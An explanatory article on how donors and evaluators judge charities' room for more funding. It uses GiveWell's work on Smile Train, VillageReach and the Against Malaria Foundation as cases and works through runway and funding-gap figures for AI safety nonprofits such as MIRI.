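# Room for more funding at AI safety organizations

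## What does it mean for an organization to have room for more funding?

Room for more funding is the amount of extra money an organization could turn into valuable work that it would not otherwise do. Charity evaluators and donors use the term when deciding where to give next. GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its work on global health, asks what an additional donation would result in, and holds that an outstanding core program is not reason enough to give. Even when a good organization asks for money, a donor still has to find out what the donation would change.

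Donors face the same problem in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its nonprofits do quite different things. Forethought researches how to navigate the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people. ControlAI campaigns among legislators. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. MATS trains new researchers, taking 100 fellows twice a year, according to Ryan Kidd's reply on its behalf in *What would your organisation do with extra funding?* (2025).

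Most funding for AI safety organizations comes from a few large funders. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* attributes about 60% of external AI safety funding to the grantmaker of that name (formerly Open Philanthropy). The figure is rough and comes from a secondary source, but if it is close to right, one grantmaker's decision can create or fill an organization's funding gap. A foundation of that size can also make grants large enough to be tied to specific projects. GiveWell thinks room for more funding is mostly a problem for individual donors, whose gifts go into a pool that someone else manages.

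### Average and marginal results

An organization's past success can mislead donors, because more money won't necessarily let it do more of the same work. GiveWell argued that Smile Train, a surgery charity, was short of skilled surgeons for its core program, not money. After the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, GiveWell concluded that the relief effort as a whole had no room for more funding, because the Japanese government could already pay for the best response possible.

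Suppose a research group spent $900,000 last year and produced nine useful reports, at an average cost of $100,000 each. It now asks for another $300,000. The group has already used its best ideas, and its senior people have no spare hours, so the money would pay for two junior hires who together finish one report. The marginal donation (the next gift, judged by what changes because of it) would therefore produce one report at three times the average cost, whereas a donor who extrapolates from the average would expect three reports.

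Economists call this pattern diminishing returns: each further dollar does less than the one before. Where it holds, estimates from past averages overstate what new money will do, as EA Forum's *Room for more funding* explains. (The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.)

Some donors try to get around the problem with a restricted gift, which the organization may spend only on a named program. GiveWell is skeptical, because most charities also hold unrestricted money and can move it. Suppose the invented group had set aside $100,000 of its general funds for a report on AI and elections. A donor then gives $100,000 strictly for that report. The group spends the gift on the report, as promised, and moves its own $100,000 to office rent, so the donor has in effect paid the rent.

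### The funding gap

Organizations usually express their need as a funding gap, which is a subtraction:

funding gap = planned spending − usable cash − expected funding

Expected funding is the income that will arrive whether or not this donor gives. Usable cash is the bank balance minus restricted gifts and any cushion the organization wants to keep. That cushion comes out of its reserves, the money it already holds and may spend freely on running costs. Runway is reserves divided by monthly spending, which is how long the organization could operate before its money ran out.

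The hypothetical group plans to spend $1.2 million next year, or $100,000 a month. It has $600,000 in unrestricted reserves, a runway of six months. It wants to keep four months of spending in reserve, which leaves $200,000 to spend, and it expects $700,000 from its regular donors. That leaves a gap of $300,000. Other people could honestly choose different figures for the same group.

| Who does the sum | Planned spending | Usable cash | Expected funding | Gap |
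|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group itself | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| A donor who accepts a three-month cushion and forecasts more income | $1,200,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
| A board member who wants faster growth, a bigger cushion and a cautious forecast | $1,500,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 |

Planned spending may be the least firm of the three terms, since an organization can always write a larger plan. In *Fundraising 2017*, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, gave £2.5 million as the minimum it wanted to raise that year, but said it could spend £5.1 million in a growth scenario and £7.3 million in a "stretch growth" one. The largest figure is nearly three times the smallest, so a donor would learn little from seeing only one of them.

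Evaluators also rely on the organization's judgment. GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019) calculates the gap as the total a charity believes it can use effectively, minus what GiveWell projects its regular donors will give. Animal Charity Evaluators began its 2022 assessment with the charities' own projections.

People also disagree about how large an organization's reserves should be. On Think Tanks, a site about policy research institutes, argues that these institutes need reserves but that donors resist paying for them because reserves produce no research the donors can point to. A donor who thinks this way will count nearly all of an organization's cash as available to spend, and will therefore find a smaller funding gap.

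Expected funding is a forecast of other people's behavior, which a large gift can change. For example, when explaining a grant to CEA, Open Philanthropy (2017) estimated that its money, if it renewed the grant the next year, would let CEA budget an extra $1.25 million for 2017 and an extra $1.875 million for 2018. Another $1.875 million would partly make up for reduced fundraising from other donors and partly add to reserves for 2019. By this estimate, three-eighths of the $5 million total would not raise spending in either 2017 or 2018.

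Because of US tax law, one organization can have two separate funding gaps. A 501(c)(3) organization can take tax-deductible gifts but may lobby only to a limited extent, while a 501(c)(4) may lobby freely but its donors get no deduction. A policy group that runs both can have plenty of cash in its 501(c)(3) and still be unable to pay for a lobbying campaign.

### From gaps to returns functions

In a funding gap model, an organization needs money until it reaches a target, so it is natural to picture the value of a gift dropping sharply at that point. Max Dalton (2017), in *Defining returns functions and funding gaps*, contrasted this family of models with another, the returns function, and advised people to be explicit about which they mean.

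A returns function, R, shows how much good an organization does at each level of total funding. If the organization will have x dollars without a particular donor's gift, a gift of size d from that donor is worth R(x + d) − R(x). Donors are tempted to use the average, R(x) ÷ x, instead. For the invented group, R is nine reports at $900,000 and ten at $1.2 million.

The value of additional funding can decline gradually, without a sudden drop. One common simplification is that total good rises with the logarithm of funding, so the value of an organization's next dollar is inversely proportional to its existing funding. An organization with $2 million then gets half as much from its next dollar as it would have at $1 million, and the value keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. Somebody therefore has to choose the point at which an organization has "no room for more funding." According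 to the EA Forum entry, how steeply returns must diminish before an organization lacks room is a matter of definition.

Dalton and Owen Cotton-Barratt extended the argument in a companion paper, *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns*, which the Centre for Effective Altruism published in May 2017. They judged each model by how clear it is and how closely it fits reality. According to the summary in Effective Altruism Concepts' *Room for more funding*, they concluded that returns generally diminish smoothly, so it is generally clearer to talk in terms of returns functions.

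They argue that money beyond an organization's budget is useful even if the organization cannot expand at all this year, because the surplus carries over. The organization then needs to raise less next year, so its staff spend less time on fundraising and donors who would have covered that budget can give elsewhere. If those donors' next choice is nearly as good, the original gift indirectly does nearly as much good.

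Often the donor would do better to give directly to the other organization now. But the argument claims only that the value of giving to the first organization doesn't drop sharply once its budget is filled, and that can be true even when a better option exists. Its weak point is the assumption about where the freed money goes. If the other donors' next choice is something the first donor thinks worthless, the value does drop sharply.

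A funding gap can still be a good model when someone knows the budget well enough to identify a point where more money becomes much less useful, for example because a program ends at a fixed number of sites. GiveWell, which studies its charities' budgets closely, later graded gaps by how likely a lack of money was to hold a charity back.

Grant applications tend to include a minimum ask, a main ask and an ambitious one, which give funders a rough idea of how a project's value grows with funding. The EA Forum user plex, in *Show funders your utility function over money tool*, complains that these numbers have ambiguous meanings and that funders must guess at the curve behind them. The tool lets applicants draw the curve themselves. In a sample curve, $18,960 achieves 46% of the project's maximum value, $30,280 achieves 57% and $66,110 achieves 76%. On average, each dollar between $30,280 and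 $66,110 adds less than a quarter as much value as each of the first $18,960. The curve is still the applicant's guess, but a funder can question specific points on it.

Outsiders can also estimate how much difference more funding would make. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026), by an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports the company's AI-generated forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals. Each forecast estimated the chance that a proposal would achieve a chosen outcome if the donor gave nothing, part of the request, or all of it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism seemed the most likely to succeed. Without the donor's money, it had a 78% chance of having its journalism cited at least twice in official proceedings, and full funding raised that only to 81%. Full funding raised ControlAI's chance of listing 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than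 the United States on its campaign statements from 39% to 70%.

So the proposal most likely to succeed was among those whose chances the money changed least. The contrast is smaller per dollar, because ControlAI asked for $1 million and Tarbell for $171,000. ControlAI's gain per dollar was a little under twice Tarbell's, and the two outcomes are hardly comparable anyway. The estimates show diminishing returns in 17 of the 18 proposals, where the partial sum bought more percentage points per dollar than the remainder did. In the other, the rates were equal. A machine made these estimates without contacting the applicants, and they may reflect an assumption of diminishing returns more than any evidence of them.

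### When returns rise

Some work is worth little until it reaches a certain size. If an experiment needs two engineers at $100,000 each, almost all of the value may come from the second $100,000. Returns to funding therefore increase up to that minimum. Returns can also increase at organizations on tight budgets that have put off a hire who would open up new work, such as a fundraiser, because they would have to pay the salary without knowing what the hire would achieve.

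The rule of giving wherever the next dollar does the most good can fail when returns are rising. Two donors with $100,000 each might both decline to fund the experiment because neither donation alone would achieve anything, even though $200,000 would have made it an excellent project. They need to coordinate, or to use a platform that releases pledges only if the project reaches its funding target.

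Uncertainty reduces the problem for small donors. Suppose a salary costs $100,000, and a donor has no idea how close the organization is to affording it, so they consider every shortfall from zero to $100,000 equally likely. A $1,000 gift then has a 1% chance of making the hire possible, so its expected value is 1% of the value of the hire. For this donor, the expected value of a gift rises smoothly with its size, even though the actual value jumps only when the organization can afford the hire.

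In *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects, argues that it needs well over $1 million a year, since $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years at typical stipends. It describes that as arguably a "minimum viable scale". This claim is weaker than the engineers' case because stipends are easy to divide, and half the money would still support five people for a year. Any increasing returns would have to come from work that can't be scaled down in the same way, like keeping applications open all year and finding people competent to judge them.

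The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) warns in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that donors who consider only what their money would fund at the margin reward organizations for putting their best work at risk. An organization can raise more from these donors by spending its secure income on less valuable projects and then appealing for money to save its most valuable one. An organization that runs lean and protects its core work gets less. Mowshowitz thinks donors should also reward exceptional past work and worry less about modest overfunding.

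A careful donor can make this tactic less effective by focusing more on which project the organization would cut without the donation than on which one it labels as unfunded. Money can move between budget lines, and few directors would cut their best research to pay for an office move. But many donors will take the label at face value, and organizations will have an incentive to use this tactic as long as they do.

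## How does GiveWell measure a charity's funding gap?

In its first year of research, GiveWell used its grant application to ask charities what they could do with significantly more funding that they could not do otherwise. The answers were not very helpful. According to GiveWell's *Some simple ways to check "room for more funding"*, charities tended to write what they thought a funder wanted to hear, and they often guessed wrong about what that was.

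For most of its early history, GiveWell relied on cruder checks. It examined activities that made up at least half of a charity's budget instead of judging a single program, because it doubted that donors could direct money to one program. This left it with far fewer charities to recommend, since many large organizations could not explain their work as a whole.

Late in the process, GiveWell read a charity's accounts to check whether the charity was big enough to absorb much more money and whether its spending had been growing. It took very low assets as a sign that the charity was unstable, and very high assets as a sign that it was accumulating money it could not spend well. GiveWell also asked which programs were expanding, though some charities would not say. No single bad answer disqualified a charity. GiveWell had serious questions about Smile Train after reading its accounts, but past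 spending could not show what additional donations would accomplish.

### Smile Train's shortage of surgeons

Smile Train pays doctors in developing countries to repair cleft lips and palates. Charts on its website implied that donations mostly bought surgeries at $250 each, and that more money would buy more surgeries. GiveWell's *Smile Train* (2009) compared this with the charity's tax return. Smile Train had spent about $85 million in a year and claimed 90,000 to 95,000 surgeries, or roughly $900 per surgery. Less than half of the money paid for surgeries directly. Another $23.6 million paid for free materials about clefts. Some money went to other charities, including groups that fly American surgeons abroad, which the charts had presented as the expensive way to provide surgeries.

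The $900 figure is weak evidence by itself because surgeons need training and equipment, as one of Smile Train's donors pointed out in the comments. Better evidence comes from 2006, when GiveWell's writer asked why Smile Train did not put all its money into $250 surgeries and was told there was a "doctor shortage". Smile Train was already paying for as many surgeries as it could and had money left over.

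A few weeks after the analysis, the *Virginian-Pilot* reported that Smile Train had been trying to make large unrestricted grants to Operation Smile, a rival it had accused of fabricating surgeries. GiveWell found this hard to explain unless Smile Train had run out of room for more funding in its core program. Smile Train's president conceded only that some countries, such as Somalia and Haiti, had too few surgeons to meet the need. GiveWell objected to the impression donors were given, not to Smile Train passing on spare money.

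Success can also remove the need for donations. The Aravind Eye Care System restores sight very cheaply, and its paying patients cover the cost of free surgery for others. GiveWell's *An essential question that no one is asking charities* (2009) reports that Aravind told GiveWell its core program did not need donations. Donations funded other work, such as handing out spectacles.

Restricting a gift to surgery would probably not have helped, since Smile Train could have moved its own money from surgery to other work. GiveWell's *"Room for more funding" continued* (2009) explains when a restriction does have an effect. If a charity puts $300,000 of its general funds into a program, a restricted gift of $500,000 must raise the program's budget by at least $200,000, because the charity can move only $300,000 elsewhere. The program must also be able to use the extra money well, and the shortage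 of surgeons would still have limited what a bigger surgery budget could achieve.

GiveWell guessed that restricting a gift to one program rarely works. The philosopher Toby Ord thought this too pessimistic, and guessed in the comments that perhaps half of charities would spend more on whatever program attracted restricted gifts, even when they could undo the donor's choice. He had no data and knew of no such charity firsthand. Another commenter, also without data, replied that charities have little reason to do so, because donors almost never ask for a budget broken down by program. GiveWell's rule of thumb was to find an organization whose existing priorities the donor accepts, and give without restrictions. The relevant organization is the one that controls the money. GiveWell treated a gift to the Stop Tuberculosis Partnership through the UN Foundation as a gift to the partnership, because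 it believed the foundation only passed the money along.

### Scenario analysis

In late 2009 GiveWell found a better question, which was how a charity's activities would change at different levels of total unrestricted funding. Its model answer came from VillageReach, which ran a logistics project for health supplies in Mozambique and wanted to restart it in Cabo Delgado province and part of neighboring Niassa. VillageReach already had enough money for one of these two areas. GiveWell's *VillageReach's answer to the "room for more funding" question* describes what additional money would do.

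| New unrestricted money | What GiveWell expected to follow |
|---|---|
| About $400,000 | VillageReach works in both places over the next year |
| More than $1.5 million | VillageReach plans to expand into further provinces, at about $1 million a year |
| More than $2.5 million within a year | GiveWell probably suspends its recommendation |

VillageReach first sent an estimate of the minimum it needed to keep going, rather than the maximum it could use productively. GiveWell thought funders often asked charities about stability and rarely asked about that maximum.

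The figures were projections, which GiveWell could compare with what VillageReach later did at the funding level it reached. A restricted gift can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe what the charity would have spent on the program without it. By early 2011 VillageReach had met its short-term need, and GiveWell estimated its remaining room for more funding at about $1.4 million over several years. Using the same approach, GiveWell found in late 2010 that the Nurse-Family Partnership needed more money only in the very long term.

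Not every charity could answer GiveWell's questions. The Stop Tuberculosis Partnership reported a gap of about $10 million a year and named countries where it had cut reserve stocks of drugs, but it gave no scenarios with numbers, so GiveWell couldn't say concretely what an extra donation would do. The process also took GiveWell and the charities a lot of time, so GiveWell did it only for charities it already thought highly promising.

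### The Against Malaria Foundation gets too much money, and too little

A scenario can fail if the charity receives the money but doesn't carry out the planned work. GiveWell named the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, its top charity in late 2011. By November 2013, GiveWell had tracked $10.6 million in donations to AMF from its recommendation. AMF had funded one distribution of about $1 million in Malawi and was still holding most of the rest.

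GiveWell's *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status* attributes much of AMF's difficulty in closing deals to the recommendation itself. Before the recommendation, AMF's largest distribution had been 270,000 nets, in partnership with a nonprofit. Afterward it had money for about four million, which meant negotiating with national governments. Those governments could often turn to much larger funders that asked for less data. AMF also preferred to pay only for nets, not shipping or monitoring, partly because it had promised the public that donations would buy nets. GiveWell suspected this made deals harder to close, but AMF denied that it was a major factor.

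GiveWell still believed there was a shortage of nets, though probably a shrinking one. But a shortage does not establish that a particular charity can turn the next donation into nets within a reasonable time. GiveWell stopped recommending AMF until the charity had committed most of its money.

AMF disagreed, saying that it could give out every net it could buy if it tolerated high rates of theft, but that it owed its donors the patience to avoid that. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, kept AMF on its own list and wrote in *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013) that the two evaluators disagreed less than it might appear. A donor willing to wait two years for the nets can reasonably see plenty of room for more funding, even if a donor in a hurry sees none.

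GiveWell also thought that AMF's problem might have eased if it had received $30 million to $40 million, enough to supply an entire country. The smaller sums that GiveWell could direct would only have increased the number of deals AMF had to find, without making it a more attractive partner. By this reasoning, AMF had little use for another $5 million but might have used another $30 million well, so a single funding gap figure could not show how the value of extra money depended on the amount.

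In 2014 AMF agreed to fund about 676,000 nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo for roughly $2 million. It committed most of its money to this and other distributions in the DRC and Malawi. GiveWell restored AMF to the list that year.

### Ranking gaps instead of charities

Until 2015, GiveWell reported each charity's room for more funding as a single number, which combined what the charity would spend in the next 12 months, what it needed to avoid slowing down, and money that would be especially important to its growth. These distinctions mattered more once the charities could absorb more money and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with GiveWell, wanted to give more. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) therefore split each charity's gap into parts.

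| Part of the gap | Definition |
|---|---|
| Capacity-relevant | Money especially important to the charity's development and success as an organization, as well as to its program. It might pay for fundraisers, entry into a new country, or avoiding a cutback that would damage later growth. |
| Incentive | Enough to ensure that each top charity gets at least $1 million because of GiveWell's recommendation, so that other charities have a reason to try to qualify |
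| Execution Level 1 | Money for the core program, up to the amount at which the charity has about a 50% chance of being held back by lack of funds in the coming year |
| Execution Level 2 | Further money, up to the amount at which that chance is about 20% |
| Execution Level 3 | Further money, up to the amount at which that chance is about 5% |

GiveWell then ranked these parts against each other, because a charity's first million dollars can have a very different effect from its twentieth million. A better charity probably won't need its Level 3 funding, so GiveWell can rank that funding below the Level 1 funding that a weaker charity probably will need.

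The execution levels show roughly how the value of an extra dollar falls as a charity raises more, since the chance that a charity is short of money is also the chance that another dollar changes what it does this year. GiveWell estimated that, per dollar, AMF's nets did about ten times as much good as giving cash to poor households, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats parasitic worm infections, did about five times as much. As AMF moves through Level 2, its chance of being short falls from 50% to 20%, so the value of an extra dollar falls from five times that of cash to two times. For SCI in Level 1, the chance falls to 50%, and the value of an extra dollar falls from five times that of cash to two and a half times. GiveWell ranked those two gaps as equal. Multiplying the chance of being short by the estimated good per dollar leaves out the value of money carried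 into the next year, but it reproduces most of GiveWell's ranking of the execution gaps.

AMF was negotiating five deals in four countries, worth $70.4 million, and could continue only if it had the money to pay for them. It had $18.5 million, and GiveWell expected it to receive another $1.6 million by the end of January from donors GiveWell had not influenced. That left a gap of $50.3 million.

$70.4 million − $18.5 million − $1.6 million = $50.3 million

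GiveWell classed the first $6.5 million of this as capacity-relevant, because it would let AMF enter a fifth country with a fifth partner and show whether AMF could work there. The other $43.8 million was Execution Level 1. Levels 2 and 3 added $24 million each, for a total of about $98 million. AMF's gap could fairly be put at either $50 million or $98 million, depending on how confident one wanted to be that it would need the money.

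GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures give about $44.4 million to its four top charities, filling the highest-ranked funding gaps first. Two of the four were Deworm the World, which supports deworming programs, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households.

| Rank | Charity | Part of the gap | Size | Recommended grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deworm the World | Capacity-relevant | 7.6 | 7.6 |
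| 1 | AMF | Capacity-relevant | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | GiveDirectly | Incentive | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | SCI | Incentive | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | GiveDirectly | Capacity-relevant | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 2 | Deworm the World | Execution Level 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | AMF | Execution Level 1 | 43.8 | 16.3 |
| 3 | SCI | Execution Level 1 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 3 | AMF | Execution Level 2 | 24.0 | 0 |

Filling the gaps at rank 1 took $16.1 million and left $28.3 million for rank 2. When gaps tied in rank, GiveWell gave each an equal amount until one was full. Deworm the World, AMF and GiveDirectly each got $3.2 million, which filled Deworm the World's gap. AMF and GiveDirectly then each got another $5.6 million, which filled GiveDirectly's gap. The last $7.5 million went to AMF.

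AMF still lacked $27.5 million at Level 1, and GiveWell expected only about $15 million from all its other donors by the end of January, so it advised individuals to give to AMF. It rated Deworm the World's programs just as highly per dollar, but ranked the charity third for individual donors because Good Ventures would already have covered the most valuable parts of its gap.

Despite the ranking, GiveWell called funding AMF a good but risky bet. AMF had reached no new distribution agreements in 2015 and had worked with only two partners in two countries. GiveWell also warned that it might not know for two or three years whether the distributions had worked.

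A year later, in *Our updated top charities for giving season 2016* (2016), GiveWell raised the incentive to $2.5 million per charity. It also divided some execution levels into slices and ranked the slices separately, because it expected returns to fall within those levels. It forecast $27 million from donors other than Good Ventures. It expected $9 million of this to come from donors who chose from the list themselves, and subtracted that amount from the charities' gaps. The other $18 million would come from donors who followed its advice, and was just enough to fill the next $13.5 million of AMF's gap and $4.5 million of SCI's. GiveWell therefore told donors to give 75% to AMF and 25% to SCI.

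By 2019 GiveWell was measuring gaps over three years. That year it gave low priority to a $1.7 million gap for Deworm the World's work in India, even though it estimated that the work did 100 times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. Deworm the World already held enough to pay for the work for three years, so a donation was unlikely to change anything soon.

### Only what clears the bar

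Under its 2015 scheme, GiveWell looked at a charity's plans and judged how likely it was to need the money. GiveWell (2021) defined room for more funding as the total value of the funding opportunities that meet a specific cost-effectiveness bar. In its example, two opportunities would each spend $5 million on malaria medication and do eight times as much good per dollar as giving out cash, and a third would give out $20 million in cash. If the bar is eight times cash, there is $10 million of room for more funding. GiveWell doesn't count the $20 million, even though the organization could spend it.

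The rule immediately affected how much GiveWell planned to give. In 2021 GiveWell expected to have $560 million but to find good enough uses for only $450 million, so it planned to hold the other $110 million until it found better uses. GiveDirectly, which could have spent the money at once, told Devex it worried that the decision would hinder the effort to end extreme poverty (*GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later*). GiveWell replied in effect that it expected to find much better opportunities within a few years, and that these would outweigh the harm of waiting.

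GiveWell has since raised its estimate of the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly's main program to three or four times the old figure. Its benchmark is no longer that program but the value of raising the consumption of someone living on $2.15 a day. The new benchmark is close to the old one, so the multiples remain comparable, and GiveDirectly is still below the bar. But the bar is less exact than it looks, since an estimate can triple, and GiveWell itself describes its cost-effectiveness numbers as extremely rough.

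The bar also moves with GiveWell's income, because GiveWell sets it at the level where it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above it. GiveWell lowered the bar from eight times the benchmark in November 2025 to six times by May 2026 because it expected to have more money. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that the change may allow around $90 million in grants this year that it might not otherwise have made. Those programs gained room for more funding even though the programs themselves had not changed.

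Most grants are well above the bar. GiveWell estimates that the average for 2025 was 16 times the benchmark, twice the bar at the time. The bar is a better guide than the average to what an extra dollar does. Both figures depend on measuring every program in one unit, which is much harder for research and advocacy groups.

GiveWell now rarely asks a donor to fill a particular charity's gap. It committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026) recommends GiveWell's All Grants Fund, which can pay for anything GiveWell supports, from established programs to pilots and research. One of its fundraisers explained in 2024 that GiveWell can't name the grant a given donation would make possible because its researchers adjust to their budget all year. With less money, they might start a program in one country instead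 of two, or fund a grantee for three years instead of five. As a result, there is no list of rejected projects in December that a late donation could fund.

AMF no longer has its earlier difficulty. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes the largest grant GiveWell has ever made, which funds about 92 million nets through AMF. The grant is more than five times the $50.3 million funding gap in 2015.

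### Should a large funder leave a gap open?

The funding gaps GiveWell published in 2015 totaled about $228 million, more than a third of which was GiveDirectly's. Good Ventures could have filled them all. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Ben Hoffman found it strange that a foundation planning to give away around $10 billion would leave excellent charities underfunded and ask the public to help.

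Hoffman considered two reasons why Good Ventures might not fully fund the top charities. The first was that it expected to find better uses for its last dollar, but he said this left it unclear why it funded those charities at all. The second was that it feared other donors would withdraw if it promised to cover everything. Hoffman disliked treating fellow donors as opponents in a negotiation, and argued that a fair share for so large a foundation would probably exceed 80% anyway.

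Hoffman also thought that partial funding misled people. It implied both that the top charities were among the best things Good Ventures could fund and that there wasn't enough money for them. For both to be true, poverty programs would have to absorb billions of dollars at GiveWell's quoted cost per life saved, which Hoffman found implausible. He thought that either those costs were wrong, or returns would fall steeply as the charities grew, or a few billion dollars could wipe out whole categories of disease. He called the result "funding gap theater". He argued that Good Ventures should fund the charities fully or stop, and offer refunds to donors who felt misled.

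GiveWell favored partial funding because Good Ventures might do more good by saving money for later, and because filling every gap would crowd out smaller donors, who may have fewer strong opportunities of their own. In 2016, GiveWell expected Good Ventures to cap its giving to the top charities at $50 million because the Open Philanthropy Project, then part of the same organization as GiveWell, expected to find more and better grants.

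In its reply to Hoffman, GiveWell said it took no position on how Good Ventures should spend its last dollar, because GiveWell's job was to recommend charities. Open Philanthropy's staff had considered that question and regarded their answer as unstable. GiveWell still considered its top charities the best option it knew of for donors with little time to research. It hoped that its coming legal separation from Open Philanthropy would clear up some of the confusion.

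That partly answers the complaint. A foundation that can research unusual grants may have better options than a person choosing a charity in an evening, so the two can reasonably spend differently. GiveWell also published the size of each gap and how much of it Good Ventures would fill. But a donor who read only the recommendation could easily have thought the nets depended on small gifts, when they depended at least as much on a foundation's decision to save its money.

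The disagreement matters less now. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion, and it expects this to make GiveWell's least cost-effective grants roughly as good as its own. If so, it no longer has its main reason for leaving gaps open, which was that it could use the money better elsewhere. But it based the commitment partly on future funding, which it concedes will quite possibly never arrive.

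## How much money does the organization already have, and how much will come anyway?

In 2015 GiveWell subtracted the Against Malaria Foundation's cash and expected donations from the cost of five specific deals. AI safety organizations rarely publish plans that exact, but a donor can often find out how much money they hold. US charities publish tax returns, and some also publish audited accounts. Forecasting donations is harder, because a single gift can exceed everything an organization received in the previous three years.

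### Working out the runway

An organization's runway is its reserves divided by its annual spending. If the organization is growing, the spending figure should come from next year's budget, because last year's accounts would overstate the runway. The reserves figure takes more care, since a charity's total assets usually include some that can't be spent on salaries.

Property is the easiest to spot. Furniture, buildings, improvements to a rented office and the right to occupy an office under a lease all count as assets. A donor should leave them out of the money available unless the organization plans to sell them.

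The donor should also subtract gifts restricted to a named project from the organization's available funds, unless the budget includes that project. If it does, the donor can either count both the gift and the project's costs or leave both out.

Promised grants are easy to count twice. US charities generally record an entire unconditional multi-year grant as income when the funder commits to it. If a foundation promises $3 million over three years and pays the first $1 million now, the accounts will show about $3 million of income, with the unpaid $2 million as an asset called "grants receivable." Only $1 million can pay staff this year. The rest belongs in expected funding for the years it will arrive.

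These choices make a large difference for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This Berkeley nonprofit spent two decades mainly on technical research and now tries to persuade policymakers and the public to stop the race to build AI that far surpasses people. MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025) list total assets of $16.5 million at the end of 2024, including $1.1 million for the right to use its office and $0.3 million of furniture, equipment and office improvements. Subtracting those and a few smaller items leaves $15.0 million of financial assets.

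Donors had restricted $6.3 million of that. Only $166,000 was for a particular project, AI Impacts. The rest was restricted by time, and most of it came from one gift. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI tokens that it sold for $15.6 million. The donor let MIRI spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million in 2025.

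The auditors' note on MIRI's available money subtracts all $6.3 million in restricted funds, leaving $8.7 million available within one year. But the donor's terms released $5.6 million of the restricted funds in 2025, so a reader who relied on the note would have underestimated MIRI's runway by more than nine months.

| What the donor counts as reserves at the end of 2024 | Amount | Runway at MIRI's 2025 spending of $7.1 million |
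|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $16.5 million | 28 months |
| Total assets minus liabilities | $15.2 million | 26 months |
| Money the audit note treats as available within a year | $8.7 million | 15 months |
| The same, plus the gift released in 2025 | $14.3 million | 24 months |

The last row is the best estimate. A stricter calculation would also subtract MIRI's $110,000 in unpaid bills. The liabilities also include a $1.1 million lease, but subtracting it would count the rent twice, because the annual budget already includes rent.

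MIRI's 24 months of runway depended on the stock market, because $12.6 million of its money was in investments. A 20% fall in their value would have cost MIRI $2.5 million, or about four months of spending.

### What a Form 990 shows

Donors can't always get audited accounts, but most sizable US charities must file Form 990, a public tax return. It shows income and spending by type, assets, liabilities and the pay of senior staff. It also separates donor-restricted net assets from unrestricted ones. Charities with income under $50,000 need only send an electronic postcard, according to *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns.

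The tax form covers a past year, so it doesn't include next year's budget or a forecast of donations. It can also differ from the audit. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) gives its 2024 revenue as $1.53 million, while the audit gives $2.07 million. Nearly all of the difference is gains on investments that MIRI had not sold, which the audit counts as revenue and the tax form does not. Both documents give the same net assets, $15.2 million, so the balance sheet is a better starting point for a donor estimating runway.

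The form also comes out months after the year it covers. The IRS's *Annual exempt organization return* gives the deadline as the 15th day of the fifth month after the accounting year ends, which is May 15 for a charity that uses the calendar year. An automatic extension adds six months. MIRI signed its return for 2024 on November 7, 2025, more than ten months after the date of the balance sheet. Someone who looked up a charity in October 2025 might have found no figures more recent than December 2023.

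A donor therefore usually has to ask the organization for its current balance and can use the old return to check whether the answer is plausible.

### MIRI's $6 million gap

In December 2025, during its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI said it expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves if it raised nothing more, after spending about $7.1 million (MIRI, 2025). That figure is plausible given its accounts. MIRI began the year with $15.0 million in financial assets, so spending $7.1 million would leave $7.9 million. Donations and investment returns would have had to supply the other $2.1 million, and they supplied about that much in 2024.

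MIRI's median forecast for its 2026 spending was $8 million, with large uncertainty about how many people it would hire and which projects it would start. It aims to keep at least two years of spending in reserve.

runway = $10 million ÷ $8 million a year = 1.25 years, or 15 months

funding gap = (2 × $8 million) − $10 million = $6 million

MIRI could already pay for everything in its median plan for 2026 and still have $2 million left, so a donor who thought one year of reserves was enough would have found no gap. With no other income, the $6 million would let MIRI end 2026 with a full year of spending in the bank instead of three months.

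| 2026 spending | Runway on $10 million | Gap with a one-year target | Gap with an 18-month target | Gap with a two-year target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.1 million (no growth) | 17 months | None | $0.7 million | $4.2 million |
| $8 million (median forecast) | 15 months | None | $2 million | $6 million |
| $10 million (upper forecast) | 12 months | None | $5 million | $10 million |

With a two-year target, every extra dollar in the annual budget adds two dollars to the gap, so the gap more than doubles between the first row and the last even though spending rises by only about 40%. The gap in the last row matches MIRI's "stretch target" of $10 million, which MIRI said would let it hire and start projects much faster while keeping two years of runway.

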